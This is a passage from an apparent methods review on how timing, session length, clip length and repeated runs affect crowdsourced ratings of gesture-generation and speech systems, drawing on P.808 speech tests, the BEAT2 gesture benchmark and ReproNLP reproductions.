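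An invented example shows which comparisons timing can distort. A developer compares systems A and B on a five-point scale, using one batch of raters in the morning and another at night. Morning raters would give A an average of 3.5 and B 3.4. Night raters score everything 0.3 points higher.

| Design | A, morning | B, morning | A, night | B, night | A's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the morning, B at night | 3.5 | – | – | 3.7 | −0.2 |
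| Both systems in each batch | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Both in each batch, with phones common at night | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

With separate batches, the worse system, B, wins by 0.2 points. Recruiting more raters narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make the result more accurate. Suppose each system had its own 300 raters, who each gave it ten scores, and raters' leniency had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, with taste and noise as in the earlier examples. The 95% confidence interval would put B ahead by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores.

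When both batches include both systems, the night raters' generosity is a run offset that cancels out of the comparison, but it still affects the absolute scores. A developer who reports only the night batch can claim 3.8 for A, although the same system scored 3.5 in the morning.

The effect added in the last row of the table does not cancel, because viewing on a phone at night lowers the score of A, the system with the better finger movements, by 0.2 points and leaves B's unchanged. A would therefore lead by 0.1 points in a study run only in the morning and trail by 0.1 in one run only at night. Averaging the two batches gives a tie, which is fair if the intended audience is split equally between morning and night viewers.

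Having every rater see every system gives the most protection from a rating offset between groups recruited at different times. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation*, each participant rated 23 clips that rotated among recorded motion and two generation systems, so a generous evening group would have raised the scores of all three. *Reality Check* (2026), a study of how an avatar's face affects ratings of its gestures, showed each participant synthetic motion from only one AI model, so any comparison between its models also compares different people. If the software assigns models at random as people arrive, each model gets a similar mix of early and late participants. If it fills all the places for one model before moving on to the next, any effect of arrival time will appear as a difference between the models.

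### Staggered release and timestamps

Staggered release means opening a study's places in small batches at different times. *A Precautionary Tale*, a study of decisions during the pandemic, released 50 places on Mechanical Turk about every three days between 20 March and 14 May 2020. For an experiment with Indian and American workers, Mark Keuschnigg and his colleagues posted four batches a day, in the early morning and late afternoon in each country. CloudResearch recommends slowing data collection to control the hour, weekday and time zone, and its software can set a delay between batches.

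For a gesture study, each batch has to include every system. Spreading the batches over time then keeps one unusual group of raters from determining the whole result. It also limits the advantage of people who watch for new tasks, because some places open when they are away or after they have already taken part. The batches need to cover several mornings and several nights, since one night might differ from one morning for reasons unrelated to the hour, such as a public holiday or a well-paid study opening at the same time.

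Timestamps let researchers check whether the gap between two systems' ratings changes with the time of day. They need to record the order of arrival as well as each rater's local start time, because 9 pm in London is mid-afternoon in Chicago. Arechar and colleagues recommend that papers report the time of day and days of the week of data collection. Releasing a timestamp with each vote would also let others test for effects that the organisers did not consider.

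Such checks are less sensitive than the main comparison. In the invented example, 300 raters who each score both systems ten times give a standard error of about 0.05 points for A's overall lead. If half rate in the morning and half at night, the standard error for the change in A's lead between morning and night is twice as large, about 0.11. The example's change of 0.2 points would barely be detectable, even though it reverses the ranking. A study of ordinary size can therefore detect only large effects of timing on the ranking, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the hour made no difference.

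Staggering recruitment over a week does not control for changes that take months. A rolling leaderboard can detect those by rating some older systems again in every round, alongside the new ones. If the gaps between the older systems shrink between rounds, the raters have probably become less careful or less able to see the differences, and the organisers should not conclude from a new system's narrow lead that the improvement is small.

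## Study length and clip length

Ratings can change between a rater's first clip and their last. Raters learn what to look for, adjust how they use the scale and get tired, and some leave early. Gesture researchers limit the length of sessions and clips, but measurements of how length affects ratings come from tests of speech, sound and video quality.

### Early and late ratings

Seufert and Hoßfeld (2016), in *One shot crowdtesting*, compared people's first ratings with ratings from whole sessions. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Microworkers watched five ten-second videos, each with different content and a randomly chosen level of compression, and rated them from 1 to 5. They had no training, so they had nothing to compare the first video with. For the video with the most ratings, first ratings were visibly lower than the average of all ratings.

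None of the 25 combinations of video and compression level showed a significant difference between the first ratings and the overall average. But the 1,445 ratings included only about 12 first ratings per combination, so a difference of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. The overall average also included the first ratings, which shrinks any measured difference by about a fifth.

*Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* also reports that ratings rose slightly but significantly towards the end of a long test of synthetic environmental sounds. The researchers tentatively attributed the rise to habituation. Such a drift would create a run offset between studies of different lengths, for instance if a developer repeated a 10-clip study with 40 clips per person.

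Practice can also make ratings more accurate. Polzehl, Naderi and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness in Speech Quality Assessment and Temporal Training Expiry in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, found that ratings of damaged speech agreed slightly better with laboratory scores the longer people worked.

### What random order can fix

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale rise steadily by 0.4 points from the first clip to the last. If every rater saw all of system A's clips before any of system B's, the order alone would raise B's average rating by 0.2 points relative to A's. Random order removes this bias on average, because both systems' clips have the same expected position. The drift still adds noise, because each clip's rating depends partly on when it was shown. With the residual noise of 0.8 points used in earlier examples, the study would need about 2% more ratings to compensate.

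Fatigue does far more harm if raters stop comparing the clips. If everyone guessed on the last five of 25 pairs, Elo gaps would shrink as much as in the earlier example with 20% guesses, and detecting a small difference between two systems would take over 50% more votes. Showing the pairs in random order spreads the guesses evenly across the systems, which protects the ranking on average but doesn't restore the gaps. In the BEAT2 protocol, these raters would also pass every attention check, because the last check comes about 80% of the way through.

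Random order also doesn't help if experience changes what raters like. New raters might enjoy a system's lively movement and notice only later that it repeats the same few gestures. That system would score lower in longer sessions.

### Task length and drop-out

Zequeira Jiménez, Mittag and Möller (2018), in *Effect of Number of Stimuli on Users Perception of Different Speech Degradations*, tested whether task length affects how people perceive particular types of damage to speech. They divided 209 online listeners into three groups, with tasks of 10, 20 or 40 recordings.

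Zequeira Jiménez (2022), in *Influencing Factors in Speech Quality Assessment using Crowdsourcing*, recommends tasks of 10 to 20 recordings because this length encourages people to take part and shortens the time needed to collect the ratings. Neither reason depends on people rating less carefully in longer tasks.

People on many platforms can do one task after another, so even short tasks can add up to a long session. ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) recommends splitting a large test into tasks of a couple of minutes each. It also recommends bonuses for people who rate at least half of the material, since those who drop out early add to the error from individual differences.

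*Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) describes the three speech tests behind the recommendation of 60 votes per condition. Some participants contributed far more than others.

| Platform | Recordings per task | People | Average votes per person | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of equal contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
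| Mechanical Turk | 10 | 68 | 147 | 139 | 36 |
| Clickworker | 15 | 64 | 80 | 49 | 47 |
| Microworkers | 10 | 144 | 49 | 31 | 101 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how many people, each giving the same number of votes, would average out differences in taste as well as the actual participants did. On Mechanical Turk, where the organisers paid bonuses for doing more tasks, 68 people did this only about as well as 36 people voting equally often would have. The Microworkers test limited each person to ten tasks.

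A gesture study with a fixed number of screens avoids most of this imbalance, but its length can still affect who finishes. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) let raters stop after one batch of images or do a second after a compulsory three-minute break. The 132 raters completed 179 batches, so about 47 of them (36%) continued. These raters may have been keener than the rest, so a fair test of fatigue would compare their second batch with their first.

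### Training and room tests that expire

Polzehl and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out how often raters need retraining. For training, raters listened to 12 examples of damaged speech. They could then rate up to 200 recordings on their phones or tablets, pausing whenever they liked. The training expired after a set time, which differed between four groups, and raters had to repeat it before they could continue.

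| Training valid for | People | Ratings per person | Correlation with laboratory scores | Average error (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 67 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 40 minutes | 18 | 89 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1 day | 33 | 48 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Polzehl and colleagues concluded that an interval of about 40 minutes between training sessions was best for this task, and suspected that more frequent training broke people's concentration. The groups were too small to support such an exact figure. The one-day group did worst, but its members each gave only about half as many ratings as those in the 40-minute group, so less practice could explain part of the difference.

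ITU-T cites this experiment when it advises that access to the rating task should ideally expire within 60 minutes. For speech, it sets a maximum of 24 hours. A gesture study that takes 25 minutes would finish before either deadline. Retraining matters more for a rolling leaderboard, where a rater may return after several months.

The P.808 software tests a listener's surroundings with four pairs of recordings, so people hear eight clips before a task that typically contains 12. Naderi and Cutler let people skip the test for 30 minutes after passing it, which cut listeners' working time by 40%. That is close to the most it could save, since the test accounted for eight of every 20 recordings.

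But a quiet room can become noisy within half an hour. Naderi and Cutler measured the time saved but did not compare different expiry times. They suggest monitoring background noise continuously and repeating the test when conditions get much worse.

### Where session limits come from

The BEAT2 protocol suggests 25 screens per rater, which take about 25 minutes. Playing every clip once would take only about eight minutes, so raters spend most of the session reading, replaying clips, choosing and ticking reasons for their choices. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a study of voice AI, found that raters needed about twice the total length of the audio. BEAT2 raters take about three times the length of the video, so the running time of the clips alone is a poor guide to session length.

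Twenty-five minutes is fairly long for Prolific. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) surveyed crowd workers about studies that had invited them back for several sessions. On Prolific, 72% of these sessions lasted 15 minutes and 20% lasted 30.

*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, by a team at Cisco, recommends at most three blocks per person, with up to 26 recordings in each, to prevent fatigue. It also recommends that online listeners compare at most six versions of a recording at once, whereas the standard for expert listeners allows 12. The team based the limit of six on its own experience and calls for research on attention span to establish it properly. The GENEA Challenge pages with seven or eight videos would exceed this limit, although a limit for sound may not suit video.

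Researchers who collect ratings of images and video also set daily limits to prevent fatigue, but these limits vary widely. *A Multi-annotated and Multi-modal Dataset for Wide-angle Video Quality Assessment* (2025) used sessions of 50 videos, 24 hours apart. *AGAV-Rater* (2025) allowed 60 clips a day, while *FVQ* (2025) allowed up to 1,000 face videos in half a day. *ARIQA-3DS* (2026) showed 300 still images in 30 to 40 minutes and encouraged people to do only one session a day. Some material is quicker to judge, but the limits differ so much that they look more like local convention than measurements of when raters tire.

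Another precaution is a compulsory break. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), a study of images redrawn in another style, included one halfway through the session. Every participant had the break, so we cannot tell from this study how much it helped.

### Clip length

Most experiments on video quality use ten-second clips, according to *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016). Nagy and colleagues chose seven to twelve seconds for BEAT2 after informally watching material from every speaker in the test set. They found that shorter clips too often contained no gestures, while longer ones were hard to watch closely throughout or varied too much in quality to rate easily.

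The Cisco team used recordings that averaged 6.4 seconds, shorter than the 10 to 12 seconds recommended for experts. It reasoned that untrained listeners replay sections less often and need recordings short enough to manage. Online platforms also have enough people to rate more recordings, which can make up for the shorter length.

Clip length could favour some gesture systems over others. About 59% of the BEAT2 clips contain at least one complete semantic gesture, which is a gesture related to the content of the speech. Shorter clips would contain fewer of these gestures, so a system designed to produce them would have less chance to stand out.

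Longer clips could expose other weaknesses. AMUSE, one of the systems in the BEAT2 benchmark, can generate only ten seconds of motion at a time, so its developers blended two pieces to make longer clips. Limiting clips to ten seconds would have avoided these joins, whereas an AMUSE clip of 35 seconds, the length used in *DuoGesture*, would contain several. Raters who compared AMUSE with real motion disproportionately cited visible faults as a reason for rejecting AMUSE, but the published results do not show how many of those faults occurred at joins.

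### Testing for fatigue in existing votes

Researchers can look for fatigue in votes they have already collected if they recorded the order of the votes. Seufert and Hoßfeld could not apply their method to other studies, mainly because those studies lacked timestamps. The 20,000 votes that Nagy and colleagues have released could support such an analysis if each rater's sequence can be recovered.

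The simplest way to check for fatigue is to split every completed session in half and compare how often, in each half, the rater voted for whichever of the two systems most other raters preferred. A lower rate of agreement in the second half suggests fatigue. The analysis should use the same people for both halves, because those who leave early may have been less careful from the start.

The original BEAT2 realism study had 336 raters, who gave roughly 8,000 votes. If 65% of first-half votes agreed with the majority, ignoring ties, the difference in agreement between halves of about 4,000 votes each would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Since a guess agrees with the majority half the time, agreement would drop by more than that margin in the second half only if raters guessed on at least one in seven of the later screens.

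Equal agreement in both halves of a session would not rule out fatigue, because practice could offset it. Splitting sessions into shorter stretches might show agreement rising and then falling, but each stretch would contain fewer votes. Agreement can also rise for an unhelpful reason, such as raters learning to rely only on one obvious cue.

Response times help to separate these explanations. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, the median time per question was 4.5 seconds for rejected submissions and 8.6 seconds for those the researchers kept. Raters who speed up while their agreement falls are probably rushing, but if their agreement holds steady, practice is the more likely reason.

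Attention checks test more directly whether attention fades during a study. BEAT2 spaces its four checks evenly, and their instructions are equally easy to follow, so more failures on the fourth than on the first would suggest that it does. The analysis has to include the participants the protocol normally excludes, because everyone else passed all four checks.

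## What happens when the same study is repeated

Repeating a study with new raters on a new day, but the same system and protocol, shows how much the system's score can vary between runs. Speech researchers have published several such repeats. For gestures, the closest equivalent is an extension of the BEAT2 benchmark, which is not an independent repeat.

### Five runs of one speech test

Naderi and Cutler did the five runs of the P.808 test described earlier on five separate days, with an average of 89 new listeners per run. The listeners rated 700 noisy recordings, both unprocessed and processed by each of four noise-removal models. The researchers aimed for five votes per clip, or about 3,500 per model in each run.

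Between runs, the models' average scores had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.994 and a mean Spearman correlation of 0.94. The ICC for absolute agreement was only 0.719, because all the scores moved up or down together from one run to the next. When Naderi and Cutler subtracted the score for untreated speech from the others in each run, the ICC rose to 0.907. The table gives the scores after this subtraction.

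| Points above untreated speech | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Model 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Model 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Model 1 beat Model 4 by 0.29 to 0.36 points in every run. Model 3 led Model 2 in the first and fourth runs, trailed it in the second and fifth, and tied with it in the third. These two models were never more than 0.03 points apart, so no single run could have ranked them reliably.

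The standard deviation of the run offset is roughly 0.11 points, estimated from the ICC and the spread of the scores. Model 1's average lead over Model 2 was 0.12. If two developers had each tested one of these models in a separate run, offsets of that size would have put Model 2 ahead about one time in five. Model 1 scored higher in all five runs that included both models.

Some differences between runs remained after subtracting the untreated speech's score. The four models' average lead over untreated speech was highest in the first run and lowest in the fourth, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points across the five runs. Different groups of 89 people would produce that much variation by chance if individuals' preference for cleaned speech had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The change of raters is therefore enough to explain the remaining variation, and the results give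 no sign that the day mattered.

### Stable systems, unstable clips

Naderi and Cutler (2021), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, repeated a longer test in the same way, with five runs on separate days and no shared raters. The test covered five noise-removal models and untreated speech. Listeners rated the speech, the background noise and the overall quality of each clip separately. The Pearson correlation between runs was 0.99 on all three scales. The Spearman correlation was 1.00 for background noise and overall quality, and 0.94 for the speech itself.

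Scores that agree well between runs can still differ from laboratory scores. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the online speech scores correlated at 0.925 with laboratory ones but typically differed from them by 0.73 points out of 5. For overall quality, the typical difference was 0.33 points.

A third study, *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023), tested many more models. It took 50 recordings from a competition to improve damaged speech, and listeners rated the originals and the output of 18 models on seven scales. This study also used five days and five separate groups of listeners. The table gives the range of correlations between pairs of runs for four of the scales. "Coloration" means an unnatural tone, such as a muffled or thin voice.

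| Scale | Models' average scores | Scores of single clips |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Speech signal | 0.95–0.98 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Noisiness | 0.95–0.99 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Coloration | 0.89–0.96 | 0.59–0.78 |

Averaging over 50 clips cancels most of the noise in the individual scores. A gesture benchmark could have the same pattern, with a stable ranking of systems but unreliable scores for individual clips. Researchers who use its votes to test an automatic metric clip by clip would then underestimate how well the metric works, because even a second group of raters would not agree closely with the first.

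Some of the five runs also agreed more closely than others. For the overall quality of single clips, the second, third and fourth runs correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90, but with the first and fifth runs at only 0.81 to 0.84. The protocol and platform were the same throughout, and the paper does not explain the difference. The first and fifth runs may have had fewer usable votes or less careful listeners. Either problem would be hard to notice from the models' averages, which correlated at 0.96 or more in all reported pairs.

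The coloration results are a reason not to treat repeatability as proof that a scale works. Online listeners' average scores for the models were fairly stable between runs, but in a separate test of nine models they correlated at only 0.49 with expert listeners' scores. The experts also agreed poorly with one another on coloration, so their ratings can't be used to determine which group was right.

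### An offset in one run of three

Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021), in *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing: Comparison Category Rating Method*, repeated a test closer to the pairwise votes in gesture studies. Listeners heard a reference recording and a processed version in random order and rated the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The 40 conditions combined different kinds of speech compression and background noise. The researchers ran the test three times on Amazon Mechanical Turk, on different days with different workers, and kept 60 to 69 votes per condition in each run.

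Scores in the third run were offset from those in the other two. Shifting and rescaling them to fit reduced the typical difference between runs from 0.175 to 0.125 points. The Pearson correlation was about 0.94 for every pair of runs, but the Spearman rank correlation was only 0.84 to 0.86. The 40 conditions spanned only 1.4 points, so many were nearly tied and small differences between runs could change their order.

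The run had no significant effect in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual listeners, so the offset may reflect only who took part. Asking for comparisons also does not automatically remove offsets. Every vote compared a processed clip with its reference, and a group of listeners who chose "worse" more readily could lower the scores of all the conditions together. In a gesture study that pairs systems with one another, such severity cancels out because a vote against one system is a vote for the other.

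The researchers also checked whether the three runs would have led to the same conclusions. They compared seven noise conditions with one another, making 21 pairs, for speech that had been compressed once and for speech compressed twice. All three runs agreed on whether the difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs for speech compressed once, and in 18 for speech compressed twice. Some disagreement is inevitable when a true difference is close to the threshold for significance. But a developer who runs a study once cannot tell which of its significant results would disappear in a repeat, even if the scores as a whole would correlate at 0.94.

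The same recordings had comparison scores from a laboratory test in the early 1990s, and these correlated with the online scores at only 0.17. The laboratory listeners had hardly marked recordings down for background noise. After consulting people involved in the original test, Naderi, Möller and Cutler suspected that this was because the listeners used only one ear, the test room was noisy, and people in the 1990s expected little from a telephone call. They concluded that the old scores should no longer be treated as the correct ones.

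An old result can still be repeatable. For another experiment in the same ITU collection, on damage to the transmitted signal, Naderi and Cutler found that scores from their P.808 software had a correlation of 0.954 with the laboratory scores and typically differed from them by 0.24 points.

### The BEAT2 ratings before and after 4,000 more votes

Nagy and colleagues first used the BEAT2 protocol to rank six gesture-generation systems and recorded human motion. Their two studies, one on motion realism and one on how well the motion fit the speech, collected about 16,000 votes. They later added Seamless, the newer model, to the benchmark and gathered more votes on the older systems at the same time, bringing the total to 20,000. The table gives the Elo ratings for realism.

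| System | First rating | Extended rating | First gap to real motion | Extended gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real motion | 1133 | 1118 | – | – |
| Seamless | – | 1112 | – | 6 |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 1084 | 31 | 34 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 1066 | 45 | 52 |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 1064 | 49 | 54 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 1056 | 63 | 62 |
| AMUSE | 824 | 818 | 309 | 300 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 684 | 432 | 434 |

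The original systems kept their order, but all their ratings fell. The fall came from how Elo ratings are scaled, not from the raters. Pairwise votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the analyst has to set their average, which was 1000 in both editions. Seamless entered 112 points above that average, so the other seven systems had to lose an average of 16 points each. Comparisons between editions of an Elo leaderboard should therefore use the gaps between systems rather than the ratings themselves.

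The gaps to real motion changed by at most nine points. This is weaker evidence of repeatability than it seems, because the extended ratings still include the original votes. If a fifth of the votes on one system were new, and those votes alone would have placed it 50 points lower, its pooled rating would fall by only about 10 points. So the new raters could have disagreed considerably with the old ones without changing the table much.

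The order of the middle systems also remains uncertain. RAG-Gesture and HoloGest are two points apart, and their confidence intervals, 1052 to 1080 and 1049 to 1078, overlap almost entirely. A better test would fit one set of ratings to the original votes and another to the new votes alone. The second set would have wide intervals, since the 4,000 new votes also had to cover Seamless.

To score speech fit, raters see a system's motion twice, once with the right speech and once with the wrong speech, so adding a new system cannot shift the other systems' scores. Real motion scored about 74% in both editions, and Seamless scored 75%. The older systems' scores hardly changed, but Nagy and colleagues do not report how many new votes, if any, these systems received in the speech-fit study. The scores may have been stable only because the votes were the same.

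### Earlier claims against the benchmark

All six of the original systems had come close to real human motion in their developers' own studies. The benchmark confirmed this for four of them. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the first set of ratings.

| System | Motion quality in the developers' study | Expected win rate against real motion in the benchmark |
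|---|---|---|
| ConvoFusion | Preferred to real motion 43–47% of the time | 46% |
| RAG-Gesture | Preferred to real motion 43–47% of the time | 44% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 out of 5, real motion 4.61 | 43% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | No significant difference from real motion | 41% |
| AMUSE | Tied with or preferred to real motion 49% of the time | 14% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | About 4.1 out of 5, real motion 4.2 | 8% |

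Poor attention checks or careless recruitment in the earlier studies could explain a gap this large for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture only if random voting had been extremely common. If attentive raters preferred AMUSE to real motion 14% of the time, about 86% of all votes would have to be guesses to bring that figure up to 45%.

A more likely cause is that the systems had changed. DiffuseStyleGesture was originally trained on a different dataset. Its developers retrained it on selected BEAT2 actors and converted its output to the benchmark's body format, which Nagy and colleagues say may have made the motion look worse. AMUSE had used BEAT2 from the start, but it does not generate leg movements, so its developers added a motionless lower body. Its longer clips also contained the joins described earlier. Among the systems that did well, HoloGest lost a component that refined finger movements,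 and Semantic Gesticulator lost the one that selects meaningful gestures.

The avatar also changed, from a plain, untextured body in the AMUSE developers' study to one with clothes, skin and hair in the benchmark. Nagy and colleagues cite a study in which realistic rendering made differences between systems easier to see. The clips, question wording and competing systems also differed between studies.

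RAG-Gesture gives the cleanest comparison because its developers submitted the published model unchanged, already trained on BEAT2. Its win rate against real motion was about the same in both studies. This result from one system is limited evidence, but it is consistent with changes to the other systems mattering more than changes of raters.

The results for speech fit differ even more from the published claims. RAG-Gesture had reported that people preferred its gestures to real ones 44.6% of the time, and Semantic Gesticulator had scored slightly higher than real motion on semantic accuracy. In the benchmark, DiffuseStyleGesture and HoloGest scored about 60%, Semantic Gesticulator 57%, and the other three close to the 50% expected by chance.

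The two kinds of study measured different things, so their findings do not contradict each other. The earlier studies mostly compared different motions, so raters could prefer smooth movement whether or not it fitted the words, as in the 2020 GENEA Challenge. The benchmark changes only the speech. Nagy and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to this difference, and the discrepancy would remain even if both studies had used the same raters at the same hour with the same attention checks.

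### Changing one thing on purpose

To find the effect of one detail of a study, researchers have to vary it while holding the others as steady as possible. Some studies of speech quality and data labelling come close to this.

Naderi, Möller and Cutler also compared three tests of the same recordings, which covered 48 kinds of damage to speech. In the first, laboratory listeners gave each clip a single rating. Online listeners did the same in the second test, and in the third they compared each clip with the undamaged original.

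| What differed | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or online, both with single ratings | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Single ratings or comparisons, both online | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Both place and format | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The rating format affected the scores more than whether people listened in a laboratory or online. The clearest example was speech with 20% of its data packets missing, which leaves audible gaps. It came last of the 48 when laboratory listeners gave single ratings, but 22nd when online listeners compared it with the original. The researchers suggest that people who had heard the complete sentence could follow the damaged one and found the gaps less disturbing. Seeing real motion alongside a generated clip could similarly make some gesture faults more noticeable and others less so, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

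Changing the questionnaire had less effect. Naderi and colleagues compared their seven-scale test with the older three-scale version on entries to the same competition. Scores on the shared scales correlated at 0.95 to 0.97. Only two of the nine teams swapped places, and those two were tied on the seven-scale test.

In *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019) repeated experiments on different platforms and dates. Under certain conditions, data quality differed significantly between platforms but remained stable over time on the same platform. A result that is stable on one platform may therefore not hold on another.

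In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) deliberately varied the group of raters. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged facial expressions in the same videos, making four million judgments in total. Pay also differed, averaging $12, $20 and $14 an hour, so a difference in ratings between the cities could have causes other than culture.

Wong and colleagues used this data to develop a measure of how well two runs agree. It takes pairs of ratings, always one from each run, and calculates

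κₓ = 1 − (disagreement about the same item) / (disagreement about items paired at random).

For numerical ratings, "disagreement" is the average squared difference. A value of 1 means that every rater in one run agreed with every rater in the other, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure is low whenever individuals disagree, even if the two groups hold exactly the same mix of opinions. The researchers therefore divide it by the agreement within each run:

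normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(agreement within run 1 × agreement within run 2).

Suppose agreement between individual raters is 0.30 in one run and 0.40 in the other, and κₓ is 0.31. The normalised κₓ is about 0.90. The raw κₓ would be low mostly because raters disagree within each group, and only slightly because the groups differ. Individual tastes vary in gesture ratings, so this distinction would help organisers decide whether a new platform or country changes the results.

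In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) recommend routinely repeating data collection. They first examine how far raters agree within one run, then repeat the collection under similar or deliberately different conditions. They applied this method to nine text and video labelling tasks, varying the interval between runs and, in some cases, the raters' qualifications. A gesture benchmark could do the same by first repeating a study unchanged to measure the normal variation between runs. If a later run used different attention checks, its results would have to differ by more than that variation before the organisers could attribute the change to the checks.

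### Repeats of text evaluations

The largest series of repeats is the ReproHum project, in which laboratories repeat published studies where people judged computer-generated text. An event called ReproNLP collects the results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight repeats of six evaluations in what is likely to be the final round.

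The original researchers supplied their materials, and each laboratory followed the original design as closely as it could. Where a detail was unclear, the organisers and the laboratories agreed on a solution. However, the raters were new, and pay may have differed from the original study because the project set it by a common procedure.

Belz and colleagues measured differences in scores with an adjusted coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread between studies as a percentage of the mean score. They describe values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. The last column gives the number of pairs of systems that had the same order in the original and the repeat.

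| What people judged | Raters in each repeat | Coefficient of variation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning (two repeats) | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of questions and answers for children | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept the meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
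| Overall quality of summaries (two repeats) | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Altogether, 29 of the 41 comparisons (71%) had the same order as in the original study, but nine of the 12 mismatches came from a single evaluation.

In that evaluation, six people rated from 0 to 100 how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The system that scored highest in the original study, with 90, scored lowest in the repeat, with 46. In the readability study, by contrast, the new raters scored all three systems 0.6 to 0.9 points lower out of 5 but ranked them in the same order. Speech tests show the same kind of run offset, but it is much smaller, as one would expect with 89 raters instead of five.

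When the study of factual errors was repeated, the gaps between systems almost disappeared. The original two raters had agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained an error, while the new pair's figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The two laboratories that repeated the evaluation of summaries ranked two systems in opposite orders, but the systems' average ranks differed by only 0.06 in one repeat and 0.03 in the other, too little to show which system was better.

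Belz and colleagues also had language models carry out the three evaluations whose repeats had produced conflicting results. For factual errors, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. For summaries, their results agreed with the original study and one of the two repeats. The third case remained unclear. Agreement with a language model is weak evidence about human opinion. Belz and colleagues also stress that a group of raters can be unusual without having done anything wrong.

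Their report also combines 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Studies with more raters generally had more repeatable scores. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a coefficient of variation below 23. The coefficient averaged 16 for relative judgments, such as choosing the better of two texts, and 23 for direct ratings. The most repeatable evaluations mostly offered only two or three answers. The evaluation closest to gesture rating, on the naturalness of synthetic speech, used pairwise votes with a tie option and had a coefficient of 14.6.

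These patterns favour the pairwise format of the BEAT2 protocol, but they do not prove that it causes better agreement. The evaluations also differed in their subject, their difficulty and how far apart the systems were. The coefficient can also mislead, because it is a percentage of the mean and becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. This may partly explain why the two worst results came from studies in which people counted facts or repetitions.

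Single repeats show how much results can depend on the raters' habits. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks. The scores differed slightly but supported the original conclusions. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of fluency. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the responses than the original participants had been. The researchers could not trace the cause because they had no access to the original participant pool or to individual responses.

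Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for text evaluations to repeat and found that only 13% of the papers had low enough barriers to be considered (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, 2023). The published repeats therefore come from studies whose methods were unusually easy to recover, and the rest of the field could be less repeatable than these repeats suggest.

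## How rating protocols are written down

Anyone who repeats a rating study has to work from a written account of it, which may be a formal standard, a piece of software, an appendix with released data, or a completed form. Each format specifies different details, and some make departures from the protocol easier to notice than others.

### A standard and its software

ITU-T P.808 is a written procedure that experimenters carry out by hand. According to Naderi and Cutler, it specifies a hearing test, a test of the listener's surroundings, a check that listeners are using both earphones, and trapping and gold questions. People first complete a separate qualification job about their hearing, language, equipment and background. The organisers then invite some of those who qualify, chosen at random.

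A study can cite P.808 but skip its hearing test, and readers will not know unless the paper mentions it. Cooper and colleagues ask reviewers to check that papers apply existing protocols correctly and justify any changes, but reviewers see only what the paper reports. Citations of P.808 also need a date, because the ITU has revised the standard since 2018.

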